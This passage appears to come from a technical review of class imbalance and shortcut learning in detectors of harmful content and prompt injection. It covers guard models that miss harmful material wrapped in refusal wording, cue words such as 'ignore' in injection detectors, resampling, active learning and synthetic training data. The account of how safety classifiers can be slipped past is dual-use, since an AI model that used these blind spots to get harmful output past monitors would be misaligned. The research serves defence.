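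The rest of SafeThinker also reduces the consequences of such an error. Fang and colleagues found that the classifier often missed disguised attacks, so requests it labels harmless go to a second model trained to refuse harmful ones. A false alarm gets no second check, because the system refuses the request immediately.

### Refusals in the training data

Guard models that judge responses can learn to treat refusal as a cue for harmlessness because of how their training examples were written. Developers often use safety-trained language models to write the harmless responses to harmful prompts, and models without safety training to write the harmful ones. Safety-trained models tend to refuse such prompts, so refusals appear almost entirely in the harmless class.

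Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, measured the association between refusals and harmless labels in two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled harmless. GR-Train contains 43,074 responses to harmful prompts, of which 19,750 are refusals, and only 114 of those refusals (0.58%) are labeled harmful.

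Refusals are usually harmless, so the association between refusal wording and harmlessness is partly accurate. But a response can contain both a refusal and harmful material, and a guard model should then judge the material. WildGuardMix contains no examples from which a model could learn this. Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording could cause guard models, including some with undisclosed training data, to miss harmful content.

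Two guard models trained on data derived from another set, Aegis2, were much less affected. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added harmless responses that don't rely only on direct refusals. Some explain the possible harm, and others offer a safer alternative or change the subject. A detector trained on these examples can't use a refusal as its only sign of a harmless response. This may explain why the two models were less affected, but they also differ from the others in other ways. A controlled test would train the same model with and without the added responses.

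Feng and colleagues also repaired guard models without retraining them, by identifying a few internal components associated with the shortcut and suppressing their effect. Across seven guard models, this reduced failures caused by refusal wording from an average of 16.39% of harmful responses to 3.44%. Ordinary harm detection stayed about the same, and F1 scores for recognising genuine refusals changed by at most 2.11%.

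The repair worked on a dataset that wasn't used to choose the components, which suggests that it did more than correct particular examples. It could still leave other shortcuts in place, and it requires access to a model's internal components.

### Cues that are partly evidence

A cue that is misleading in the training data can still be somewhat informative. Words such as "ignore", for example, are more common in prompt injections than in ordinary prompts. Li and Liu tested the effect of relying less on such cues in general by applying an existing method for reducing shortcuts to InjecGuard, instead of adding harmless prompts. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 86.7%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

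Training with the added harmless prompts gave almost the same accuracy on NotInject without that loss. These prompts used the same words harmlessly, so the detector could learn which uses were suspicious instead of giving all of them less weight. This suggests that when a cue is part of the evidence, adding the missing examples is better than suppressing the cue.

The setting of an abusive image raises the same problem. Suppose a certain kind of room appears in 60% of abusive images and 6% of harmless ones, and one image in 10,000 is abusive. The room is ten times as common in abusive images, but a detector that flagged every image showing it would flag about 1,000 harmless images for every abusive one. The setting could still help a detector rank images for human review when the people or actions in them already suggest abuse.

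It is hard to estimate how much weight a detector should give the setting. If investigators supply the abusive images and a photography website supplies the harmless ones, the room may be 100 times as common in the abusive class as in the harmless class, rather than ten times. Lighting, camera quality and image compression would probably differ too, and these are even weaker evidence of abuse. Harmless photographs of similar rooms, taken with similar cameras, would give a more realistic estimate and require the detector to learn from the rest of the image.

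Published evidence on these cues is scarcer for images than for text. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) identifies a shortage of safety benchmarks for systems that handle several kinds of input, such as images together with text. The background experiments on birds and everyday objects show that image classifiers can learn such cues, but not how much real detectors of abusive images rely on them.

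## Which imbalance remedies work for harmful-content detectors?

No resampling or reweighting method has proved consistently better than the others for harmful text. Studies that compare methods directly either find small differences or don't publish the differences. Finding new harmful examples looks more promising than repeating existing ones, but a search that starts from one kind of harm can keep missing other kinds.

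### Six strategies on five classifiers

Mishra and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their training data contain 34,946 prompt-response pairs, 3.7% of them harmful. They set aside 5,236 pairs for validation and fine-tuned five classifiers on the rest. They trained each classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, a class-weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss in separate runs.

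Oversampling and undersampling each raised the harmful share to 20%, short of full balance. To reach that share, oversampling repeated each harmful pair only about 6.5 times, while undersampling discarded about 85% of the harmless pairs. Reaching 20% in the running corpus would take about 250 copies of each harmful message.

For each classifier, Mishra and colleagues kept the strategy with the highest recall, the share of harmful validation pairs it caught. When recalls differed by no more than 0.02, they chose by F1. The table compares each classifier before and after fine-tuning with its chosen strategy. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision (the share of flags that are correct) over all levels of recall. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.036 on this test set.

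| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Cross-entropy | 0.076 → 0.683 | 0.145 → 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.357 → 0.646 | 0.445 → 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.252 → 0.885 | 0.250 → 0.807 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.615 → 0.685 | 0.596 → 0.655 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.099 → 0.706 | 0.110 → 0.654 |

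No strategy is best overall, and the margins between them are unknown because Mishra and colleagues publish no scores for the strategies that did worse. The gains in the table reflect both fine-tuning and the strategy. Llama Guard's clear lead could come from the model, the weighted loss or both.

Four different winners among five classifiers is also about what chance would produce. If all six strategies were equally good and each classifier's winner were random, the expected number of different winners would be 3.6. The validation set has only about 190 harmful pairs, from roughly 64 prompts, so at a recall of 75% the sampling error would be about three percentage points even if the pairs were independent.

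Choosing by recall may also have favoured rebalancing, which tends to raise both recall and false alarms at a fixed threshold. Mishra and colleagues later tuned each classifier's threshold for F1, but they don't say which threshold they used when comparing recall. Plain cross-entropy still did best for DeBERTa, despite this possible disadvantage.

Llama Guard, the best of the five classifiers, depended most on the response. With only the prompt, its AUPRC fell to 0.052, while the other four still scored between 0.38 and 0.51. A malicious prompt is only weak evidence that the response may be harmful, since at least 93% of the responses to such prompts were safe.

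A classifier could also learn to treat Gemma's style as a sign of harm, because Google's three Gemma models wrote 43% of the responses but about 65% of the harmful ones. Oversampling leaves Gemma's share of each class unchanged but repeats the same harmful Gemma responses. Mishra and colleagues don't report separate detection rates for each model that wrote responses, so we can't tell whether any strategy made a classifier rely on style.

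### Voting and rebalancing at GermEval 2026

GermEval 2026 was a competition to detect harmful content in German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, describe the system that won all four subtasks:

| Subtask | Largest class | Smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Winning macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
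| Calls to action | 14,405 | 1,434 | 10 | 89.56 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 13,818 | 53 | 261 | 71.63 |
| Violence | 15,901 | 27 | 589 | 54.84 |
| Defamation | 2,848 | 415 | 7 | 83.02 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so the class for glorifying violence, with 27 training tweets, counts as much as the class with 15,901. The two subtasks with low scores have the highest imbalance ratios, but they also have more classes (four and six, while the others have two).

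For each subtask, nine fine-tuned language models vote on every tweet. Steigerwald and colleagues credit the results to the models' tendency to make different mistakes. Their cross-validation figures support a moderate benefit. The winning ensemble, which used one vote from each of its three groups of models, scored roughly 0.5 to 3.5 points above the best single model's average. The gain was largest on the two most imbalanced subtasks.

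The study compared two ways of training each of five language models. One version generated the label as text and was trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The other used a new classification layer and was trained with focal loss and inverse-frequency class weights. Because the versions differed in both output method and loss, the comparison does not isolate the effect of rebalancing. Across four subtasks, the cross-entropy version scored higher in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the average difference was at most 0.6 points in any subtask.

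The weighted focal loss did not stand out on the violence subtask, where the imbalance ratio is 589 and a powerful remedy should have. But the two versions also differ in how they produce an answer, which could hide a benefit. The team also added synthetic tweets to the rare classes, which reduced the imbalance before either loss was applied.

Focal loss also added little in a smaller experiment on text. *MUTEX* (2026), which marks toxic passages in Urdu, reports an F1 of 60.0% with class-weighted cross-entropy and 59.4% with focal loss. The imbalance there is mild, since 28% of the labels mark toxic text. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) uses the same class weights in both losses, which is a good way to compare them because any difference then comes from focal loss's extra emphasis on difficult examples.

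The GermEval team also tried a more extreme form of rebalancing, training some models only on the rare classes. These models can never vote for the majority class, so they affect the result only when the other models disagree.

The winning ensemble for detecting attacks on the democratic order included a specialist model with 128 billion parameters. An ensemble with an 8-billion-parameter specialist flagged too many tweets and scored 64.37%, but it also differed from the winner in one of its other two groups of models. For detecting violence, ensembles with specialists scored between 61.7% and 66.3% in cross-validation, above the eventual winner's 57.2%. On the hidden test, they scored only 50.4% to 51.1%, below the winner's 54.8%.

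Those test differences are uncertain. If glorification is as rare in the test set as in training, only about seven of the 4,108 test tweets belong to that class. Correctly classifying one more of them could raise macro-F1 by nearly two points.

Fine-tuning made a larger difference than any of these choices. Compared with prompting, it improved the 128-billion-parameter model by 7 points on calls to action, 36 on the democratic order, 23 on violence and 13 on defamation. Language ability alone was not enough to separate legitimate criticism of the government from illegal agitation as the competition defined them.

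### Repeating content with new questions

Oversampling normally repeats the whole input. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the harmful content but rewords the text around it. Shieldstral is a guard model with three billion parameters that answers yes-or-no questions about texts and images. Each input has an instruction (which may set how strict to be), a question (such as "Does this content promote violence?") and the content itself.

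One violent message gives several training examples when it is paired with different questions. The answer is "yes" to whether the message is unsafe or violent, and "no" to whether it contains a kind of harm that is absent, such as fraud. The "no" examples are hard negatives because the message is harmful, but not in the way the question describes.

A message usually contains few of the many possible kinds of harm, so "no" examples outnumber "yes" examples. Calvi and colleagues compensate by repeating each "yes" example and rewording the instruction and question in every copy. The rewording should stop the model from tying its answers to one phrasing of a policy.

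Rewording the question leaves the message unchanged, however, including its slang, topic and any trace of its source. Suppose each harmful message in the corpus appeared with ten wordings of "Is this harmful?" and each harmless message appeared once. The forum would supply 900 "yes" examples and 9,990 "no" examples, while other sources would supply 100 and 89,910. The odds of a "yes" would still be 81 times as high for forum messages as for the others.

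The hard negatives help more, but only with specific questions, such as whether a message contains fraud. They have no effect on the general question of whether a message is harmful. A harmful forum message now appears with both answers, so the model can't decide whether it contains fraud from the forum's slang alone. The slang could still help if most harmful forum messages were threats and the question were about violence.

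Calvi and colleagues report that their detector averages an F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, the same as a guard model with 20 billion parameters. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the repetition. A version of the detector trained only on public datasets, with reworded copies and hard negatives, caught 46.0% of violations in a validation set with new categories, at 90.8% precision. Adding newly written harmful content raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 75.9%.

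The model therefore seems to learn something from new content that it does not learn from new questions. But the same language models wrote both the added training examples and the validation set, so part of the gain may come from the style the two sets share.

### Imbalance without labels

Resampling and reweighting require labels. Unsupervised elicitation instead tries to extract knowledge already encoded in a language model, without using labels for the task. One such method trains a probe on the model's internal states to give opposite scores to a claim and its negation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unsupervised elicitation methods on unlabelled training sets dominated by one class.

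In the study's closest test to harm detection, the methods ranked sequences of computer commands by how likely they were to be malicious. Of the training sequences, 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. At 99% or 100%, only one method achieved a ranking accuracy (AUC) above 0.75. It learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, so the imbalance among the command sequences couldn't affect it.

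That method reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Another method, trained on a balanced set, reached 0.75 with the smaller model. Training on an easier task can therefore avoid the imbalance, but the result depends on whether the model generalizes from that task to a very different subject.

Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On solutions to maths problems, two methods did at least as well after training only on wrong solutions as after balanced training, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. The same methods did much worse after training only on correct solutions, so the class ratio alone doesn't predict the damage. A harm detector would usually face the less favourable case from the command experiment, with almost all its unlabelled examples safe.

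A developer could use a weak classifier to guess the labels and then resample by those guesses. Canavan and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it. Any attacks that the weak classifier mistook for safe commands would stay rare after the resampling.

### Finding new harmful examples

Active learning uses a classifier to select which unlabelled texts people label next, then retrains it on the larger labelled set after each round. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in 2022 to find rare kinds of harmful content for the company's moderation model.

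The method needs some harmful examples to start with, and finding them by random sampling takes a lot of labelling. If 1% of texts are harmful, labelling 1,000 random texts yields about ten harmful examples, and at the corpus's lower rate it yields about one. Developers therefore tend to start with a keyword search or another heuristic, which finds some kinds of harm more easily than others.

In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested whether active learning can recover from a starting set with hateful comments about only one group. The target was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of 31,587 social media comments. The starting set had 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. Of the 424 hateful comments in the training data, 240 targeted other religious groups, and active learning had to find them.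 Silcock and Löwe ran each strategy 25 times.

The usual strategy, least-confidence sampling, is to label the texts whose predicted probability of being hateful is closest to 0.5. The resulting classifier found only 2% of the test comments that targeted the omitted groups, fewer than with random sampling. If a classifier confidently labels an unfamiliar kind of hate speech as harmless, this strategy will never select those texts for labeling.

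Discriminative active learning did much better, finding 55%. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then selects the texts that look least like those already labelled. This selection doesn't depend on the first classifier's predictions of which texts are hateful.

Silcock and Löwe also tried versions of the search that drew candidates more evenly from texts predicted to be hateful and texts predicted not to be. These versions recovered less of the omitted hate speech than the original method, probably because they relied again on the biased classifier's predictions. Balancing by predicted class can therefore preserve a gap in the data.

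The difference between strategies was easy to miss in overall F1, which gives most weight to the largest kinds of hate speech. Discriminative active learning's F1 was not significantly different from the best strategy's. On news articles, almost every strategy found a topic that the starting set had omitted, so the risk of missing part of the target class seems greater when that class is hard to recognise. Precision on hate speech stayed below 20% for every strategy, so more than four in five flags were wrong.

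For the corpus, this suggests that a search starting from harmful forum messages should also look for messages unlike them. Requesting labels only for borderline cases could produce many more examples of the kinds of harm found on the forum and few from elsewhere.

Active learning helps less when harmful examples are already common in the pool. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found that it had no reliable advantage over random sampling for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They had already used a language model to remove comments on other topics, and about 22% of the remaining comments were hostile. Random sampling finds plenty of hostile comments at that rate, so the result is weak evidence about pools where only 1% or 0.1% of examples are harmful.

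The alternative was to have a language model label the entire filtered pool. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, whereas 3,800 human labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on the machine labels outperformed those trained on the human ones. This advantage depended on asking the model separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively.

At the same price, labelling 100,000 messages would cost about $110. But if harm were as common in them as in the corpus, and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless messages, it would flag 999 harmless messages and at most 100 harmful ones, so people would still need to check the flags.

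The filter could also discard harmful messages before anyone labels them. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check 500 of the roughly 252,000 discarded comments and found none about immigration. Even if GPT-5.2 judged all 500 correctly, the true rate could still be 0.6%, or about 1,500 missed comments about immigration. That could be a substantial omission, since GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 comments in the pool as hostile. Having people check a larger sample would give a more reliable estimate.

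### Which image findings hold for text?

The warning about long training also applies to text, since the worst-group accuracy gained from oversampling collapsed on CivilComments as it did on CelebA. Focal loss also gives mostly weak results on text, as it does on images, although Mishra and colleagues selected it for LAYA.

Oversampling seems to work better on text than on CIFAR-100-LT, where it lowered accuracy. This may be because Mishra and colleagues started from pretrained models and repeated each harmful pair only about 6.5 times per pass, compared with about 22 times for the rarest images in CIFAR-100-LT. The text result doesn't show that repeating each pair hundreds of times would be safe.

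The usual remedies may achieve little when imbalance is severe. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) tested them on two-class sets of plant, insect and animal images in which the rare class made up 1% of the training data. Undersampling, focal loss and oversampling all did worse than a class-weighted loss. Of these three, undersampling did best on plants, focal loss on insects and oversampling on animals, with scores ranging from 50.0% to 58.7%. If the scores are accuracies on balanced test data, as seems likely, guessing would score 50%.

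Undersampling left only 188 to 249 training images in that experiment, about as few examples as it would leave in the corpus. A class-weighted loss keeps all the data, and it did best for Llama Guard and in the Urdu experiment too, so it is a sensible first choice for a detector. However, the evidence is limited, and the size of the weights still needs testing.

Changing only a small share of CLIP's weights protected its accuracy on rare image classes better than full fine-tuning did, but Calvi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two approaches for Shieldstral, a text model. On one validation set, F1 was 87.8% with full fine-tuning and 87.1% with limited changes, and on another it was 83.9% and 84.4%. However, Shieldstral learned from tens of millions of examples, so these results don't show what happens with 100 harmful messages.

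None of these text comparisons includes logit adjustment, balanced softmax or retraining the last layer on balanced classes. Logit adjustment after training would add nothing to the threshold tuning that Mishra and colleagues already did, but the methods that change training could still matter.

The comparisons of strategies also don't show whether oversampling makes text detectors rely more on a message's source. One could test this directly by training the same guard model with each strategy on data where most harmful messages come from one forum, then measuring how many harmful messages from other sources each version catches at the same false positive rate.

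## Can context mixing be used to train harmful-content detectors?

X-ray baggage screening already uses a form of context mixing, and adding realistic composites to real training scans has improved detectors by roughly one to two points. There seems to be no published controlled test of context mixing for harmful text. Text is also harder to mix, because moving a passage to a new context can change whether it is harmful.

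### Prohibited items in X-ray scans

Weapons are even rarer in luggage than harmful messages are in the corpus. *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (Sigman, Spell and colleagues, 2020) reports that US airport checkpoints caught 4,432 firearms in carry-on bags in 2019, among about a billion passengers, or roughly four per million passengers.

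In *SIXray*, Miao, Xie and colleagues (2019) measured how classifiers' performance changes as prohibited items become rarer. They collected 1,059,231 scans from subway stations, of which 8,929 showed a prohibited item, and built three subsets with different shares of harmless scans. The table gives the average precision (a measure similar to AUPRC) of a ResNet-34, in per cent.

| Harmless scans per positive scan | Positive scans | Five item types, mean | Guns | Pliers | Scissors |
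|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,929 | 74.8 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 53.0 |
| 100 | 8,929 | 52.7 | 83.1 | 55.2 | 16.1 |
| About 1,000 | 1,000 | 33.3 | 72.1 | 14.2 | 7.1 |

Part of this drop would occur even if the detector's error rates stayed the same, because the test scans have the same ratios as the training scans. A detector that catches 80% of the items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless scans has a precision of 89% at the first ratio, 44% at the second and 7% at the third. The last subset also has far fewer positive scans, so it combines imbalance with scarcity. But the number of examples doesn't fully explain the drop, because the score for pliers fell much further than the score for guns, even though pliers appear in more of the full dataset's scans (3,961 against 3,131).

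Miao and colleagues also tried a loss that ignores a harmless scan once the network gives it a low enough score. This added 1.9, 1.0 and 3.1 points to the mean in the three subsets, so it recovered only a small part of the drop.

Threat image projection superimposes a prohibited item on a scan of a harmless bag. Airports use it to monitor human screeners, and researchers have adopted it to make training images. X-rays suit this kind of mixing because they pass through objects, so the item and the bag both stay visible. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, derive the correct way to combine them. If an object has optical depth φ, the intensity that reaches the scanner is

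I = I₀e^(−φ),

where I₀ is the intensity of the source. When two objects overlap, their optical depths add:

I = I₀e^(−(φ_item + φ_bag)).

If a knife lets 20% of the X-rays through and the clothes around it let 50% through, the overlap lets 10% through. Mixup with equal weights would give 35%, so the knife would look more transparent under the clothes than on its own.

The label is equally easy to handle. A gun is prohibited in any passenger's bag, so moving it to another bag doesn't change the correct label.

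#### Real scans against composites

Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, trained the same object detector on real scans, on composites, and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping the total number of images the same. They tested each version on real scans, with these average precisions in per cent:

| Training images | Firearms | Firearm parts | Knives | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
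| Real | 91 | 88 | 85 | 88 |
| Composites | 86 | 80 | 66 | 78 |
| Half real, half composites | 87 | 81 | 74 | 81 |

The mixture replaced half of the real scans, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of adding composites while keeping all the real data. The composites also contained fewer distinct items. Bhowmik and colleagues made them from 123 isolated objects, about 62 images per object, and the detector trained on composites missed knives that looked very different from those objects. Context mixing only places existing items in new contexts, so applying it to the 100 harmful messages in the corpus wouldn't add new kinds of harmful message.

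Splice artefacts don't seem to have been the main problem. If the detector trained on composites had learned to find the joins, it should have beaten the one trained on real scans when both were tested on composites, but both scored 91%.

Later experiments added synthetic images to the full set of real ones. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection*, and Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *BGM*, used the same dataset, PIDray, and the same baseline detector. PIDray divides its test scans into three levels of difficulty. The scores are mean average precision in per cent, on a stricter scale than in the previous table:

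| Added to ordinary training | Easy | Hard | Hidden | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 69.7 | 52.1 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 75.4 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 66.7 |
| CutMix | 73.3 | 68.5 | 52.1 | 67.7 |
| Copied and pasted objects | 75.4 | 69.4 | 46.4 | 67.3 |
| Threat image projection | 74.9 | 70.9 | 51.1 | 69.0 |
| Blended background patches | 76.9 | 70.5 | 52.9 | 70.1 |
| Items painted into real scans | 76.8 | 71.7 | 54.1 | 70.7 |
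| Wholly generated scans | 73.1 | 65.2 | 45.3 | 64.9 |

Mixup and copy-and-paste, which ignore how X-rays combine, helped on easy scans but lowered accuracy on hidden items by six or seven points. Threat image projection gained 0.6 points overall. Sun and colleagues did better by using a diffusion model to paint a prohibited item into part of a real scan, then partly covering the item with another object. Some of that gain may come from the new item shapes the model draws.

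Wholly generated scans lowered the score by 3.5 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to backgrounds that differ from those of real luggage, which is a reason to take contexts from real traffic instead of generating them.

Liu and colleagues' method copies pieces of a bag's harmless contents and blends them into other parts of the same scan, along with semi-transparent patches of random colour. This improved results more than threat image projection did. Another possible advantage is that a visible blend doesn't indicate a weapon, since blended patches appear where there is none.

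These gains are all modest, and the scores have no error bars. When Sun and colleagues replaced the detector's ResNet-50 with Swin, a newer image network, the score rose from 68.4% to 76.1%. Adding painted items still raised the Swin score by 2.0 points.

Wen and colleagues report a much larger effect on a different task. Their model answers multiple-choice questions about scans, such as how many batteries a bag contains. Adding 3,000 composites to both stages of training raised its accuracy from 64.7% to 72.8%. The composites made up only about 6% of the dataset but supplied heavily obscured items that existing data often lacked. An extra 3,000 real scans of obscured items would have made a useful comparison.

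#### When weapons and harmless bags have different sources

Luggage screening has a problem much like the gaming-forum one. Sigman and colleagues had scans of bags in which contractors had staged weapons, and scans of ordinary bags from working checkpoints, which they assumed were harmless. All the weapon examples therefore came from the staged bags.

A detector trained on both staged bags and checkpoint scans made no false alarms on test scans from the checkpoints, but still made ordinary mistakes on the staged bags. Sigman and colleagues took this as a warning, because the network could apparently recognise checkpoint scans, perhaps from noise at the edges of the image or from bags queued close together, and suppress every detection in them. It might then miss a real weapon at a checkpoint.

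As a remedy, Sigman and colleagues train a second network to identify which source a piece of background came from, using the detector's internal features, while training the detector to make this impossible. The method compares only areas without a weapon, because weapons appear in just one source and matching whole images could teach the detector to ignore them. Sigman and colleagues report some improvement on staged bags, but withheld the results on checkpoint scans for national security reasons. The checkpoint results matter most because the method aims to reduce false alarms there.

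Threat image projection is a more direct remedy. If a developer projects weapons into checkpoint scans, both classes come from the same source and differ mainly in the projection itself.

### Splicing harmful messages into harmless threads

For a message, the closest equivalent of a bag is the thread around it. Suppose a developer pastes each of the corpus's 100 harmful messages into ten threads chosen at random from harmless traffic. As in the earlier example, this lowers the forum's share of harmful examples from 90% to 10% and removes the cue:

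| Harmful training examples | In forum threads | Elsewhere | Odds of harm on the forum, relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90 | 10 | 81 |
| Spliced only | 100 | 900 | 1 |
| Both | 190 | 910 | 1.9 |

Keeping the 100 originals leaves some of the cue, which the developer could correct by giving them less weight.

If only the harmful messages are spliced into other threads, the join becomes a new cue, as it can in images. A pasted message may answer a question that nobody asked, change the subject or mention a person who isn't in the thread. Suppose 5% of ordinary harmless threads change subject abruptly. A detector that relied on the break would wrongly flag about 5,000 of the corpus's 99,900 harmless messages, and would tend to miss threats that fit their conversations.

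The developer therefore has to splice harmless messages too, at the same rate and in the same way. The choice of harmless messages also matters. Ninety per cent of the pasted harmful messages come from the forum and contain its slang. If the developer takes the pasted harmless messages from random traffic, only 10% of those will come from the forum. Gaming slang in a thread about cooking would then be nine times as common in harmful examples as in harmless ones, so the pasted messages would still contain the forum cue.

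Drawing 90% of the pasted harmless messages from the forum fixes this. With 1,000 spliced examples of each class, the counts match in every cell:

| Pasted message | Into forum threads | Into other threads |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from the forum | 90 | 810 |
| Harmful, from elsewhere | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless, from the forum | 90 | 810 |
| Harmless, from elsewhere | 10 | 90 |

The thread, the message's origin and the presence of a join no longer predict the label. The corpus has 9,990 harmless forum messages to choose from, but the harmful examples still lack variety because the 100 in the second row repeat the same ten messages. A language model could also rewrite each pasted message to suit its new thread. This would hide the join but leave traces of the rewriting, so harmless messages would need rewriting too.

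Published work covers parts of this procedure. Dixon and colleagues added harmless comments that mention social groups, and *CAPTURE* places harmless prompts with alarming words in the context of a particular application. Neither moves harmful messages into harmless contexts while keeping everything else fixed. A controlled test would train three versions of the same detector, one on repeated originals, one on splices of harmful messages only, and one on matched splices of both classes. It would then compare how many unspliced harmful messages from outside the forum each version catches.

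### When a new context changes the label

A threat can stop being a threat when it appears in a different context. "You're dead the moment you leave the building" is alarming in a private message, but not in a thread about a shooting game, anews report that quotes it as evidence of harassment, or a novel where a character says it. A harmless message can also become threatening. "I'll be outside your house at eight" is normal when arranging a lift, but not in a thread where the other person has asked the sender to stop writing.

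CMO and context-shift augmentation assign labels by a fixed rule, which is reasonable for images because a goose is still a goose in a new landscape. A new context can make a harmful message harmless, so for text the rule would produce wrong labels, concentrated in the cases that a detector already finds difficult. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 spliced harmful messages become harmless in their new threads, mostly as quotation, fiction or talk about a game. If the corpus has only 50 correctly labelled examples of this kind, the wrong labels would outnumber them four to one, and the detector would learn to flag people who quote threats to report them.

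A person or a language model therefore has to judge every spliced example again as a whole. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for machine labels, 1,000 examples would cost about a dollar, although people would still need to check a sample. The developer should keep the examples whose labels changed, with their new labels. Discarding them would leave only messages that are harmful in every setting, so the detector would not learn when context matters.

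This also limits which threads are suitable. The message would never appear in many randomly chosen threads, so the detector is trained mostly on implausible combinations. Choosing threads on related subjects would make the examples more natural but preserve some of the old association between subject and harm.

### Pairs that differ only in what makes them harmful

Another approach is to change the content while keeping the context the same. A counterfactual pair consists of two examples that are as similar as possible but have different labels, so their shared setting, length and style can't explain why the labels differ.

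Kaushik and colleagues tested this on film reviews in 2020. They asked people to change each review just enough to reverse its verdict. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised reviews did poorly on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both. However, a review's verdict usually depends more on its own words than on who is speaking to whom.

Hateful Memes, a dataset that Facebook researchers published in 2020, applies the idea to pictures with captions. For many hateful memes, it includes a "benign confounder", a harmless version with a different picture or caption. A caption about how someone smells might be an insult over one picture and a compliment over another, so neither the caption nor the picture determines the label alone. The best model tested at the time reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for people. This gap shows that the dataset was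 difficult for models then, but it doesn't measure how much a detector gains from training on the confounders.

*Falcon* (2026), an X-ray dataset, uses a similar method. It starts from 7,000 scans of bags with various combinations of components, including inert substitutes for explosives. A program then removes one component, such as the battery, the detonator or the main charge, and fills the gap. Pasting in a single object would not be enough, because the harm lies in a combination of parts, as it often does in text. However, filling the gap could leave an artefact. If only incomplete devices have been altered, a classifier could learn that a smoothed patch means "incomplete". A sensible control would be to remove an unrelated object from scans of complete devices and fill the gap in the same way.

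In the corpus, a developer could write one harmless counterpart for each harmful message, including 90 for the forum. Adding these to the training data without sampling them more often would barely change the forum cue. The forum's share of harmless messages would rise from 10% to 10.08%, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to 8.9. If half of all harmless training draws came from the counterparts, the forum's share of harmless draws would be 50% and the ratio would be 1.8.

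The counts understate how much pairs can help, because a network can't label both members correctly using only what they share. But the network could memorise the pairs, especially if training repeats each one hundreds of times. Writers may also make the same kind of change repeatedly, such as adding "in the game" to every threat, and the detector could learn to treat that phrase as a sign of harmlessness.

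*Shieldstral* creates hard negatives in the opposite way, by keeping the message and changing the question asked about it. Counterfactual pairs suit a detector that always answers the same question.

### Synthetic examples in many styles

Developers can also have a language model write new messages instead of moving or editing real ones. Anthropic did this for the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The method starts with a constitution, a written description of categories of content. A language model that lacks the usual training to refuse requests writes queries covering these categories, then writes both harmful and harmless responses to each query. Further processing varies the examples to broaden their coverage.

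Having the same model answer each query both harmfully and harmlessly is a useful precaution, because the detector then can't tell the classes apart by topic or by which model wrote the response. The harmless responses still need to include more than refusals.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, the open-weights guard model introduced earlier, also starts from a constitution. Its developers generate matched harmful and harmless prompts for each subcategory and vary their format and style. The resulting 1,259,451 records divide as follows:

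| Type of record | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, close to a harmful category | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The imbalance ratio is 1.9 in training, compared with 999 in the corpus, so harmful examples are hardly rare in training. The harmless prompts near a harmful category work like counterfactual pairs, but there are more of them than human writers could easily produce. Ordinary messages make up only a sixth of the records but most of real traffic, so an operator would still need to set the threshold on real messages.

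The main risk is that synthetic text differs from what people write. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) hypothesizes that a classifier trained on machine-written text will be more confident about such text and less confident about real text, and proposes using this difference to find out how a classifier was trained. A harm detector would suffer most if only its harmful examples were synthetic, because machine style would then predict harm. Generating both classes removes that association, but real messages would still differ from the training data.

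*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a check that could catch some of these cues before training. In its data on Portuguese legal communications, code sets the labels and a generator then produces the text. The check gives a simple classifier only surface features, such as metadata, length or the presence of a phrase. If the classifier predicts a label better than it does when the labels are shuffled at random, the data contain a shortcut. The developers also plant known shortcuts to confirm that the check can find them.

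The same check would suit spliced threads. With 1,000 test examples of each class, a classifier that sees only length should score between about 48% and 52%. A score of 60% would mean that harmful and harmless splices differ in length. A second classifier could be given the thread without the pasted message, to test whether the choice of thread gives away the label. Its score would be harder to interpret if the developer has relabelled examples according to their new context, because the thread is then part of the evidence.

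### From short inputs to long ones

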